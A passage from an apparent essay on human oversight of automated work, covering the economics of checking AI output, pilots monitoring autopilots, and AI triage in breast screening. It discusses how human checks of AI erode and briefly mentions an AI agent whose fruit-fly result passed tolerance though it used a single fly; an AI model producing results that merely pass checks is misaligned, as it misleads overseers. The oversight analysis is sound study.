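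A firm could accept a chain of AI steps in which a middle step succeeds only 30% of the time, because average accuracy can hide a step like that. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI in regulated firms, tested one model that scored 92.7% across all its workflows but only 31.9% on reconciling accounts.

### Whether people use AI in chains

To test their model, Demirer and colleagues used human ratings of each task to determine which ones AI could do, and Anthropic's records of Claude use to determine which ones people used AI for. They also needed to know the order in which people did the tasks.

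The order of tasks was harder to find. O*NET doesn't give it, so the researchers asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to arrange the tasks of 872 occupations. They also used the American Productivity & Quality Center (APQC) catalogue of business processes, such as procurement and after-sales service. Practitioners had recorded its 13,482 steps in the order they do them. The catalogue doesn't record AI use, so the researchers gave each step the label of the most similar O*NET task. Many steps had no good match, and only 4% were marked as done with AI, compared with 13% in O*NET.

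They tested three predictions:

- **AI steps should sit next to each other.** They do, in both datasets, more than they would if the order were random. But runs of AI steps average only 1.45 steps in O*NET and 1.16 in the APQC data. An average of 1.45 means that at least 55% of runs are a single step.
- **People should be more likely to use AI for a task if they use it for the tasks next to it.** In O*NET, an AI-assisted neighbour went with an 11 percentage point higher chance. This shrank to between 4 and 6 points when the comparison was within similar occupations or similar activities. The APQC data had too few suitable steps for this test.
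- **People should use AI less where the steps it could do are scattered.** This holds in the APQC data. In O*NET the effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

Relying on a language model to order the tasks is a weakness. GPT-5-mini may have put tasks on similar topics side by side, and if people also choose what to bring to Claude by topic, clusters would appear whether or not anyone works in that order. Demirer and colleagues tried ten other prompts, and on average two prompts agreed on the order of about 80% of task pairs. The clustering also appears in the APQC data, where people recorded the order, so GPT-5-mini probably did not create it.

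A larger problem is that none of the tests measures whether people check the AI's work. The Claude records show that someone used AI for a task, but not whether they read the result before moving on. People who checked every step might also use AI for neighbouring tasks. The evidence therefore supports the model's account of where people use AI better than its account of where they check the results.

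### The gap between doing and checking

Demirer and colleagues let a firm move the human check but not drop it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, consider firms that may not check at all. They compare two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of *verification*, meaning checking whether an output is what was intended, depends on people:

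cost to verify = checker's wage × time until the result is known ÷ checker's experience.

A programmer learns within moments whether code compiles, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was worth backing. Experienced checkers can often judge the result sooner, which lowers the cost of checking. Catalini and colleagues count the wait as part of this cost because the checker stays responsible until the result is known. This probably overstates the cost in many jobs, since a checker can do other work while waiting and may never have to answer for the outcome.

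A firm has reason to automate a task when AI costs less than a person, and it can afford to check when verification costs less than its budget for it. This gives four zones:

| | The firm can afford to check | The firm can't afford to check |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper than a person** | *Safe industrial zone*: a short piece of code | *Runaway risk zone*: every line of a vast AI-written program |
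| **A person is cheaper than AI** | *Human artisan zone*: mending a torn jacket | *Pure tacit zone*: a decision that needs long experience and takes years to prove right |

As AI gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of verification to fall much more slowly, or even rise, so more tasks end up in the runaway risk zone.

They expect firms to organise as a "sandwich", in which people decide what they want, machines carry it out, and other people verify the result and accept liability. At the refund desk, the owner would write the policy, agents would handle the claims, and a few experts would check refunds and answer for mistakes. The sandwich is an AI chain on the scale of a whole firm. The owner keeps a lot of leverage, but the experts have leverage only if they can recognise a bad refund and have time to look for one.

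A human check at the end can provide real oversight when checking is much easier than doing the work. A mathematician can verify a proof without knowing how the AI found it. But many outputs, such as a refund letter, don't contain the evidence needed to check them. Neither did the fruit-fly result, which fell within tolerance although the agent had used a single fly.

Catalini and colleagues expect experts to check samples, because the volume of AI work will outgrow the time they have. It then matters which outputs they choose. *The Checking Problem* measures the burden as the share of output a person must still inspect if they start with the outputs the tool rates least confident. A person can't follow this order if the tool gives no confidence ratings. Even with ratings, they would inspect a confidently wrong output among the last.

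### Why a firm might not check

Catalini and colleagues argue that leaving AI unchecked can be profitable for a firm even when it is bad for everyone else. In their model, a firm spends more on verification only as long as each extra dollar reduces its own expected liability by at least a dollar. If customers or the public bear the losses from errors, the firm spends little on verification.

In the refund example, when the clerk misses one bad output in ten, the shop's best choice depends on the harm from each wrong refund, measured in minutes of the clerk's pay. Below about 23 minutes, the shop does best to run the chain with no check and accept that 74% of refunds are wrong. Between 23 and 109 minutes, it should have the clerk check the letter. Above 109 minutes, the clerk should go back to gathering the evidence and making the decision.

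Now suppose customers bear three quarters of the harm. The shop bears only a quarter, so it won't add any check until each wrong refund does about 93 minutes' worth of damage. If the damage is between 23 and 93 minutes, the harm a check prevents would outweigh the time it takes, but the shop has no reason to make one.

The same conflict can arise inside a firm. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* gives the worker and the institution separate payoffs from the same amount of checking. A clerk with a long queue may gain from approving quickly, while the mistakes hurt the shop.

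The reasoning is sound, but it isn't evidence of how often firms behave this way. One of Catalini and colleagues' examples is Zillow, a property company whose pricing algorithm systematically overvalued the houses it bought in 2021. Those purchases put Zillow's own balance sheet at risk, so the case looks more like a firm misjudging its own risk than one passing risk to others. Catalini and colleagues also expect firms to keep paying for expert checks where failure is expensive for the firm, as in healthcare, finance and defence. Stricter liability or compulsory insurance would have the same effect elsewhere. How much checking people do would then depend on who pays for mistakes as well as on how good the AI is.

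### Losing the work that trains checkers

People usually learn to check work by first doing it themselves. Catalini and colleagues call the loss of that practice the "missing junior loop". In the simple version of their model, experience grows with the time people spend on ordinary work or simulated practice, and part of it fades each year. It settles at

experience = (time on ordinary work + time on simulated practice) ÷ yearly rate of loss.

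Suppose people spend half their time on ordinary work, do no simulated practice and lose 10% of their experience a year. Their experience settles at 5 units. If AI cuts ordinary work to a fifth of their time, their experience gradually falls to 2 units, and verification costs 2.5 times as much. Only half of that fall happens in the first seven years, so a firm that stops training juniors could save money for years before it runs short of people who can check the work.

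Losing experience may not raise the cost of checking if experts' wages rise faster than their experience, as Catalini and colleagues assume in an extension. More experienced checkers are then more expensive to use, even though they work faster. Losing experience would still leave fewer people able to recognise difficult errors.

A 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and others found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to replace work, while employment was stable or grew where AI mostly assisted people.

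Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In October, the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

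Even clear employment figures would not show whether the supply of checkers is shrinking. A firm can keep its juniors but take away the work they learn from. Catalini and colleagues cite research on robotic surgery, where trainees had to find unofficial ways to learn essential skills. A firm could also hire fewer juniors and train them better.

Simulated practice is their main remedy. A trainee clerk could decide hundreds of old refunds and compare each answer with what was later discovered, without putting any customer at risk. But they point out that a firm that can simulate a task perfectly can also automate it. Trainees could learn everything already known about refund fraud from simulations and still be unprepared for a new kind. Experts' corrections to AI's work also become training data, as clerks' ordinary decisions do.

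### Whether AI can share the checking

AI could also do much of the checking. In the refund example, suppose a second AI system also reviews each output and, like the clerk, misses one bad output in ten. If its misses are unrelated to the clerk's, together they miss only one in a hundred, and the share of accepted outputs that are wrong falls from 22% to about 3%.

Catalini and colleagues object that an AI checker may miss the same errors as the AI that did the work. If the checker misses eight in ten of the first AI's errors, again independently of the clerk, about 19% of accepted outputs are still wrong. The shop might then be worse off than with no AI checker, because a clerk who sees that the output has already passed a check may look less carefully. But Catalini and colleagues assume that shared errors are a severe problem and don't measure them. The severity will differ between a second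 copy of the same model and, say, a program that compares the refund with the bank record.

Their claim that human verification will stay scarce is also partly true by definition, because they reclassify a check as execution once a machine can do it reliably, as when software runs a test on new code. They count only the checks machines can't yet do as verification, and that set could become quite small.

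*Flow-by-Flow* gives a different reason for keeping a person at the end. If an organisation holds a person accountable for the result and AI does the check, someone must still verify the AI's check. If AI does that too, its work must also be verified, and so on until a human reviewer, whose time is limited, takes responsibility.

Automatic checks help less with deciding what the output should be. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models human effort as depending on how much of a task is new and how much of the output a machine can check. For routine work with good automatic checks, such as fixing a familiar kind of software bug, human effort stays roughly constant as the task grows. For new work, automatic checks reduce the effort, but it still grows in proportion to the task because people have to specify each new part. With a perfect checker, the shop could find out whether a refund followed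 the policy, but someone would still have to decide the policy for a kind of claim the shop had never seen.

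## Aircraft cockpits: monitoring and taking over

An airline pilot supervises machines that are flying the aircraft at that moment and may have to take over within seconds, whereas a clerk who checks the final output of an AI chain can usually do so later. Aviation has used automation for about a century, so it has some of the best evidence on how people monitor machines and take over from them.

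### What pilots handed over, and in what order

Engineers automated stabilising the aircraft first. In 1914 Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a gyroscopic device that kept an aeroplane level without the pilot's hands on the controls. Later autopilots could also follow radio beacons. From the 1980s, flight management computers took over much of the planning and tracking of the route. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes how pilots enter the whole route before departure, with its altitudes and speeds, and the computer then tracks the aircraft's position and directs it to each point in turn. Another system checks for equipment failures and recommends how to respond.

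Crews shrank too. A long-haul airliner of the 1950s might carry two pilots, a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer, while most airliners designed since the 1980s need only the two pilots.

Pilots still fly the take-off and most landings. They also decide whether to go round a storm, abandon an approach or divert to another airport, and these decisions can greatly affect the outcome of a flight. But for most of a long flight they monitor the automation. For example, when the computer works out where to begin the descent, the crew is supposed to check the result with their own rough calculation. If the automation fails, they fly the aircraft themselves.

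### The Fitts list

In 1951, when computers were rare, psychologists led by Paul Fitts advised the US government on how to divide air navigation and traffic control work between people and machines. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951), contains what engineers now call the Fitts list. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant experience years later, inferring general rules from examples, and exercising judgement. Machines are better at acting fast and with force, repeating routine tasks, calculating, holding information briefly, and doing many things at once.

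Taken literally, the list means that designers should give each task to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. Machines have since caught up on several of the items assigned to people, including pattern recognition and learning from examples. A deeper fault is that the method doesn't account for the effect of automating one task on how well people do the others, which the O-ring model includes. Fitts later called the attempt to make such a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

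Designers do not necessarily follow the list either. Critics complain that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, whether or not people are good at it. The list still describes many control rooms fairly well, since computers there collect data and make routine adjustments while people diagnose and plan.

Fitts and colleagues left monitoring off the human side of their list. They thought a system in which machines did the work and people watched would often fail. People who have little to do for long periods get bored and sometimes fall asleep. They also can't make good decisions in an emergency unless they have been following events just before it. The report recommended that machines monitor people instead.

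### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, with some examples from cockpits. Her argument starts with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer couldn't work out how to automate. Since nobody chose those tasks to suit a person, they can be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may give little thought to helping anyone do them.

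Operators must then monitor the automation and take over when it goes wrong. Experiments on vigilance had found that even motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator also has no good standard for judging whether those decisions are right.

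Taking over is difficult for other reasons. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who was once expert may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. Diagnosing a fault requires knowledge that people forget if they don't use it. It also requires a sense of what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find this out. The automation may also have hidden a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer could. Operators usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual despite having had less practice.

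Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators almost never get to practise on the job. She also worried that early automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

### Experiments on watching and taking over

Much of this was argued from scattered studies. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested the part about monitoring in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between the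 two levels every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whatever the reliability. So people in these sessions were able to monitor a machine, but stopped checking it when other work needed their attention. This differs from automation bias, found in clinicians among others, where people accept a machine's suggestion against their own evidence.

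It is hard to say how large the effect would be in an airliner, where failures are far rarer than in the laboratory and crews are professionally trained. The effect also does not appear in every experiment. In a simulated air traffic control task from 1989, people with a computer aid were no worse at spotting the conflicts it missed than people who worked without one.

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, which then failed. People with a poorer understanding of the situation took longer to make decisions on their own. They lost less of that understanding when they had kept some control over the decisions while the system worked. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was that people process information less actively when they only watch.

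The part of a task that people keep also affects how well they can take over. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested 30 people on a simulated control task, with the work divided between person and computer in different ways. In normal conditions, performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions. But when the computer failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered worse. This suggests that people who make all the decisions but leave the actions to the computer may still be poorly prepared to take over.

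Drivers of partly automated cars face the same problem but have less time to respond. Sekadakis and Yannis, in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 51 studies and found that an alert to take over shortened takeover time by about 65%. But shorter takeover times went with harsher acceleration and more variation in lane position, according to NRSO, the Greek road safety observatory where they work. Urgent situations may cause both the quick reactions and the rough driving, so the correlation doesn't prove that drivers would do better if they waited.

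*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, warns that giving drivers a lot of time to take over can make them less alert, and drivers vary so much that no single time allowance suits everyone. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. A car can stop, and some driverless taxis do so and call for remote help, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying.

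### Which flying skills fade

Casner and colleagues tested, in a simulator, 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Most said they sometimes flew without the autopilot, but only two ever practised without both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which control inputs to make. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the computer.

The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, which is better than one would expect from Bainbridge's argument. On arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 8% of cases with the autopilot on, and in 15% with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The difference was not statistically significant.

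The pilots did much worse on thinking tasks. Without the flight management computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and missed approach (the climb away from an abandoned landing) without a significant error. Seven missed the point where they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. They could still operate the radio equipment, but they more often lost track of where they were and what came next.

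The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly switching off the system that would have warned the pilots. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters and 12 strayed from their altitude. In the hardest test, a blockage made every airspeed display wrong. All the pilots noticed, but 15 still followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. Half of them set it off at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

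About every two minutes during the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. When the computer was navigating, 20% of their answers were unrelated to the flight, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots who reported a larger share of unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills if they follow the computer's work and lose them if they don't.

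That explanation is plausible but unproven. The study covered 16 pilots and had no earlier test of the same people, so it can't show how good they used to be. Conditions were also harder than on a real flight, because the second pilot in the simulator had instructions not to point out problems.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, in cloud and light turbulence, with the captain on a rest break. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

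The automation returned control to the pilots without warning. The aircraft was in level flight with working engines and controls, but the displays showed wrong speeds. The flight controls also changed to a mode called alternate law, which lacked the usual protection against stalling. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

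| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Automatic thrust also disconnects. The copilot who is flying takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins. The flying copilot adds power but keeps raising the nose |
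| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agree |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

Holding a known nose angle and engine power would have kept the aircraft safe during the brief loss of airspeed data. Airbus had a procedure for this, but neither copilot called for it. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a summary of the findings, adds that neither had training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude. Long-haul crews also get little practice near the ground. The monitoring copilot had flown 204 hours in the previous six months but made only nine landings.

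The warnings made the stall harder to diagnose. Soon after the captain came back, the measured speeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the copilot who was flying later correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. A pilot could easily conclude that lowering the nose had caused the problem.

Of the four conditions for oversight, the crew had control and, at first, enough time to intervene. They lacked an accurate picture of what the aircraft was doing and the knowledge to work it out quickly. The captain, who had almost 11,000 flying hours, had even less information because he entered the cockpit after the aircraft had stalled.

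The accident closely fits Bainbridge's description of a takeover, but it isn't clear evidence of skill loss, because the pilots had never been taught the skill. That training gap may explain much of what happened. Other crews had also lost their airspeed readings to ice and flown on safely. AVweb reports that Airbus and Air France already knew about deficiencies in the probes, and that Air France had begun modifying its aircraft two days before the crash. Europe's regulator had decided not to require the change, so some of the decisions that most affected this flight were made on the ground.

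### How aviation made the role workable

Flying became much safer while pilots were handing over these tasks. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, weather forecasts and air traffic control also contributed, so the figures don't isolate the effect of automation, but they make it hard to argue that turning pilots into monitors has made flying more dangerous overall.

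Part of the improvement came from having machines monitor while pilots still act, as Fitts and colleagues recommended. Ground proximity systems warn pilots who are about to fly into terrain, and collision avoidance systems direct them to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close.

People also rescue flights in ways that accident statistics don't record. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises safety specialists for treating variation in what people do as a liability, when most of their safety measures depend on it. A few months before the Air France 447 crash, birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 over New York. The crew had about three and a half minutes, less time than the Air France crew had, and landed on the Hudson River with no deaths. But their problem was obvious from the start, which supports Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail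 obviously.

After Air France 447, regulators made airlines replace the faulty type of probe, and the BEA issued 41 safety recommendations on subjects including pilot training and cockpit design. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed. The US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines in 2013 that continuous use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Under its 2022 guidance on flightpath management, airlines should teach manual flying and monitoring, and pilots should keep practising both. An airline therefore can't save money by letting its pilots' training lapse, unlike a firm with an unregulated AI system.

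Practice has to cover the right things, though. In Casner and colleagues' experiment, pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline training did no better than other pilots when the instruments failed. The researchers suspect this is because training repeats a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, and recommended teaching operators general strategies for working out what is wrong.

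## Medical images: choosing which scans people read

Breast scans don't have to be read immediately, so software can rate every scan before anyone opens it. A hospital can then use the ratings to decide which scans people read and how many people read each one. This makes people's attention easier to organise than on a flight, where a pilot can't know beforehand which minute will need it.

### Two readers and a consensus meeting

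European programmes regularly invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Two radiologists normally read each scan. Difficult or disputed cases go to a consensus meeting, where radiologists review the scan together and decide whether to *recall* the woman for more tests.

Much of this work is repetitive. Vara, a Berlin company that sells screening software, says around 97% of scans are normal. Radiologists in the German programme interpret hundreds of images a week, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The few suspicious scans need judgement as well as good eyesight, because someone must decide how strong a sign must be to justify alarming a woman who is probably healthy. Radiologists are also scarce, which gives hospitals a strong reason to automate some of the reading.

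AI can enter this workflow in several ways:

| AI's role | People who read each scan | What radiologists keep |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reader | Two | All their old work, plus scans that only the AI found suspicious |
| Second reader | One | One reading of every scan, and the consensus decisions |
| Sorter | One or two, depending on the AI's score | At least one reading of every scan, and the consensus decisions |
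| Sole reader of low-risk scans | None for low-risk scans, one or two for the rest | The suspicious scans |

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the UK's GEMINI study, which used AI as an extra reader. The ordinary readers couldn't see the AI's result. If they decided not to recall a patient but the AI flagged the scan, two or three senior readers reviewed it.

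Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm went further and replaced one of its two readers with AI in June 2023. Nicholls, in *One AI, one radiologist*, reports the results of the trial that came first, which compared three ways of reading scans from 55,581 women:

| Readers | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI only | 861 | 246 |

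The AI and a radiologist together found 15 more cancers than the AI alone, but they also led to 695 more recalls, or about 46 for each extra cancer. The AI alone led to 3.5 recalls per cancer found. In this trial, the radiologist had much more effect on how many women were recalled than on how many cancers were found, even though the procedure makes the radiologist what Karin Dembrower, the department's head physician, calls "the lead and the decision maker".

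Since the change, the hospital's recall rate has fallen by 26% and cancer detection has risen by 12.2%, though a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of this the AI caused. Radiologists no longer work evenings and weekends to clear the queue, and they spend more of their time on women with a diagnosis.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on using AI to sort scans comes from Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI). *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

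In the AI group, a system called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Readers could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but readers were told to display the marks only after reading the scan themselves. For the riskiest 1% of scans, they were also told to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

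Sixteen radiologists read the scans, and fourteen of them had more than five years' experience doing so. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read, so they knew whether they were working with AI.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, the rate of *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, interval cancers included, that screening detected, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

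| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the programme found 29% more cancers per woman screened. The recall rate was 8% higher, a difference that chance could explain.

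The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on interval cancers. This is a good result, but it is often overstated. ecancer, a cancer news site, reported that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. That is the central estimate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces them.

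Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed afterwards. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may have helped. Some might never have caused harm, and finding those exposed women to treatment they didn't need. Hernström and colleagues have some evidence against this second possibility. Most of the extra cancers were invasive, mainly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Screening with AI did not find more of the lowest-grade *in situ* cancers, which have not invaded surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless.

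MASAI changed both the number of readers and the information they had, so it can't show which change accounted for the extra cancers found. It also tested one AI product with one maker's mammography machines.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

A Spanish trial called AITIC used the same version of Transpara as the Malmö trial but let it clear scans without a radiologist. A scan that scored 7 went to one radiologist in Malmö and to none in Córdoba. The AI was equally capable in both places, but the organisers differed in how much they were willing to delegate to it.

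OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes how researchers put the scans of 31,301 women through two procedures. In one, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, the AI labelled as normal any scan scored 1 to 7, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

The AI cleared 19,917 scans, and readings fell from 62,602 to 22,768. Cancers found rose from 198 to 228. The recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, above the limit the researchers had set as acceptable. The AI procedure found 54 cancers that the standard one missed, but it missed 24 that the standard one found. Eleven of those 24 were in scans that the AI had cleared. Radiologists in the trial could find these 11 cancers at once because they read every scan, but a clinic that stopped reading low-risk scans could not.

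In September 2026 Vara received the first EU certificate for software that reports a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, the Class IIb certificate under the EU's medical device rules covers only organised screening, and at least one radiologist must still read every scan that the software does not classify as clearly normal. No programme has to use the software, and national guidelines will determine whether one may. Vara does not expect programmes to adopt it immediately.

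PRAIM, the largest study that Vara cites for the certificate, tested AI as support for double reading, which is not the certified use. It covered 463,094 women in Germany and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of scans may have differed in other ways. The Next Web points out both problems. AITIC is closer to the certified use, but it tested a different company's product.

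Vara's answer is a monitoring system, ATMON, that tracks equipment changes, daily performance, cancer detection and recall rates at each site. If these move outside set limits, the site goes back to having radiologists read every scan. People then oversee the programme as a whole rather than single scans, which has two weaknesses. First, a small decline in detection could take a long time to show, because a site that screens 1,000 women a month might find six or seven cancers, and chance alone will produce some months with three and others with ten. Second, the site needs enough radiologists to take the work back. Vara compares the arrangement to an autopilot, and a hospital has far more time to respond than a flight crew, but it can't quickly replace radiologists it has stopped employing.

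Vara presents ATMON as the human oversight that the EU AI Act requires, though that requirement doesn't apply to AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028.

In the UK, a person will keep reading every scan for now. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) registers EDITH, a trial planned for 660,000 women that will compare standard reading with two uses of AI, as a second reader and as a sorter of scans. In all three groups, at least one person reads each scan. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

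### Whether the hard cases give radiologists more leverage

Each decision a radiologist makes matters more when they read scans alone. Suppose that each radiologist misses a quarter of cancers, that two radiologists' misses are unrelated, and that the consensus meeting confirms every cancer either of them flags. If one of the pair improves enough to catch four more cancers in every 400, the pair catches only one more on average, because the colleague would have caught the other three. A radiologist reading alone who improved by the same amount would add all four. The difference is smaller in practice because radiologists tend to miss the same difficult cancers.

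But a sorter like MASAI's mostly gives radiologists sole charge of scans that contain almost no cancers. The AITIC trial found 252 cancers across both procedures, or one in 124 women. The scans that the AI cleared contained 11 known cancers, or about one in 1,800, compared with one in 47 among the rest. Finding those 11 took 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 per cancer, compared with about 316 per cancer across the whole standard procedure.

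A radiologist who reads only the suspicious scans has more chances per hour to change an outcome, but has no influence over the women whose scans the AI clears. AITIC's overall result favours this trade-off, since it found 30 more cancers in total, but the 11 women were worse off. Whoever sets the score below which nobody reads a scan decides how to weigh those women against the others, and makes that judgement for the whole programme; the radiologists reading the scans do not.

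### When the easy scans disappear

Removing easy scans also changes how people read the rest, because cancer becomes less rare among them and inspectors tend to miss what is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

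Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare among the scans they read. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in one session, half of which had cancer, they missed 12%.

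Part of the reason is that the same sign indicates a different chance of cancer in different piles. Suppose a faint shadow is ten times as common in women with cancer as in women without it, and the AI's score does not already reflect it. At AITIC's rates, a woman with that shadow has about an 8% chance of cancer if her scan comes from the unsorted pile and about 18% if it comes from the suspicious pile. A reader who knows that the AI has removed the easy scans therefore has good reason to recall women more readily, which catches more cancers but also alarms more healthy women. This does not necessarily mean that the reader is any better at distinguishing cancer from healthy tissue. Gur and colleagues (2003) varied the share of abnormal chest X-rays from 2% to 28% in a laboratory and found no significant change in how well readers told abnormal from normal.

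Sorting raises the share of scans with cancer from under 1% to about 2%, a far smaller change than Evans and colleagues made, so the effect is probably much smaller. AITIC's higher recall rate would fit the effect, but the AI's marks may have caused it by drawing attention to more harmless spots, and recalls hardly changed in tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in layers.

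The remaining normal scans are also harder to read than the ones removed, because the AI flagged them as suspicious. Reading only these all day could be more tiring, and a radiologist who rarely sees an ordinary breast may become less sure what one looks like. EDITH plans to record how long readers spend and how many scans they read in a batch, which should help test this.

The opposite problem arises if a programme keeps one person reading the scans that the AI rates as low-risk. At AITIC's rate, someone who read 5,000 of these scans a year would come across about three cancers. This is close to the monitoring work that Fitts and Bainbridge thought people did badly.

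### Accepting the AI's mistakes

A radiologist who reads mammograms alone with an AI can protect patients from its errors only by disagreeing with it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested whether radiologists disagree when the AI is wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. They were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

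| Readers' experience | Number of readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

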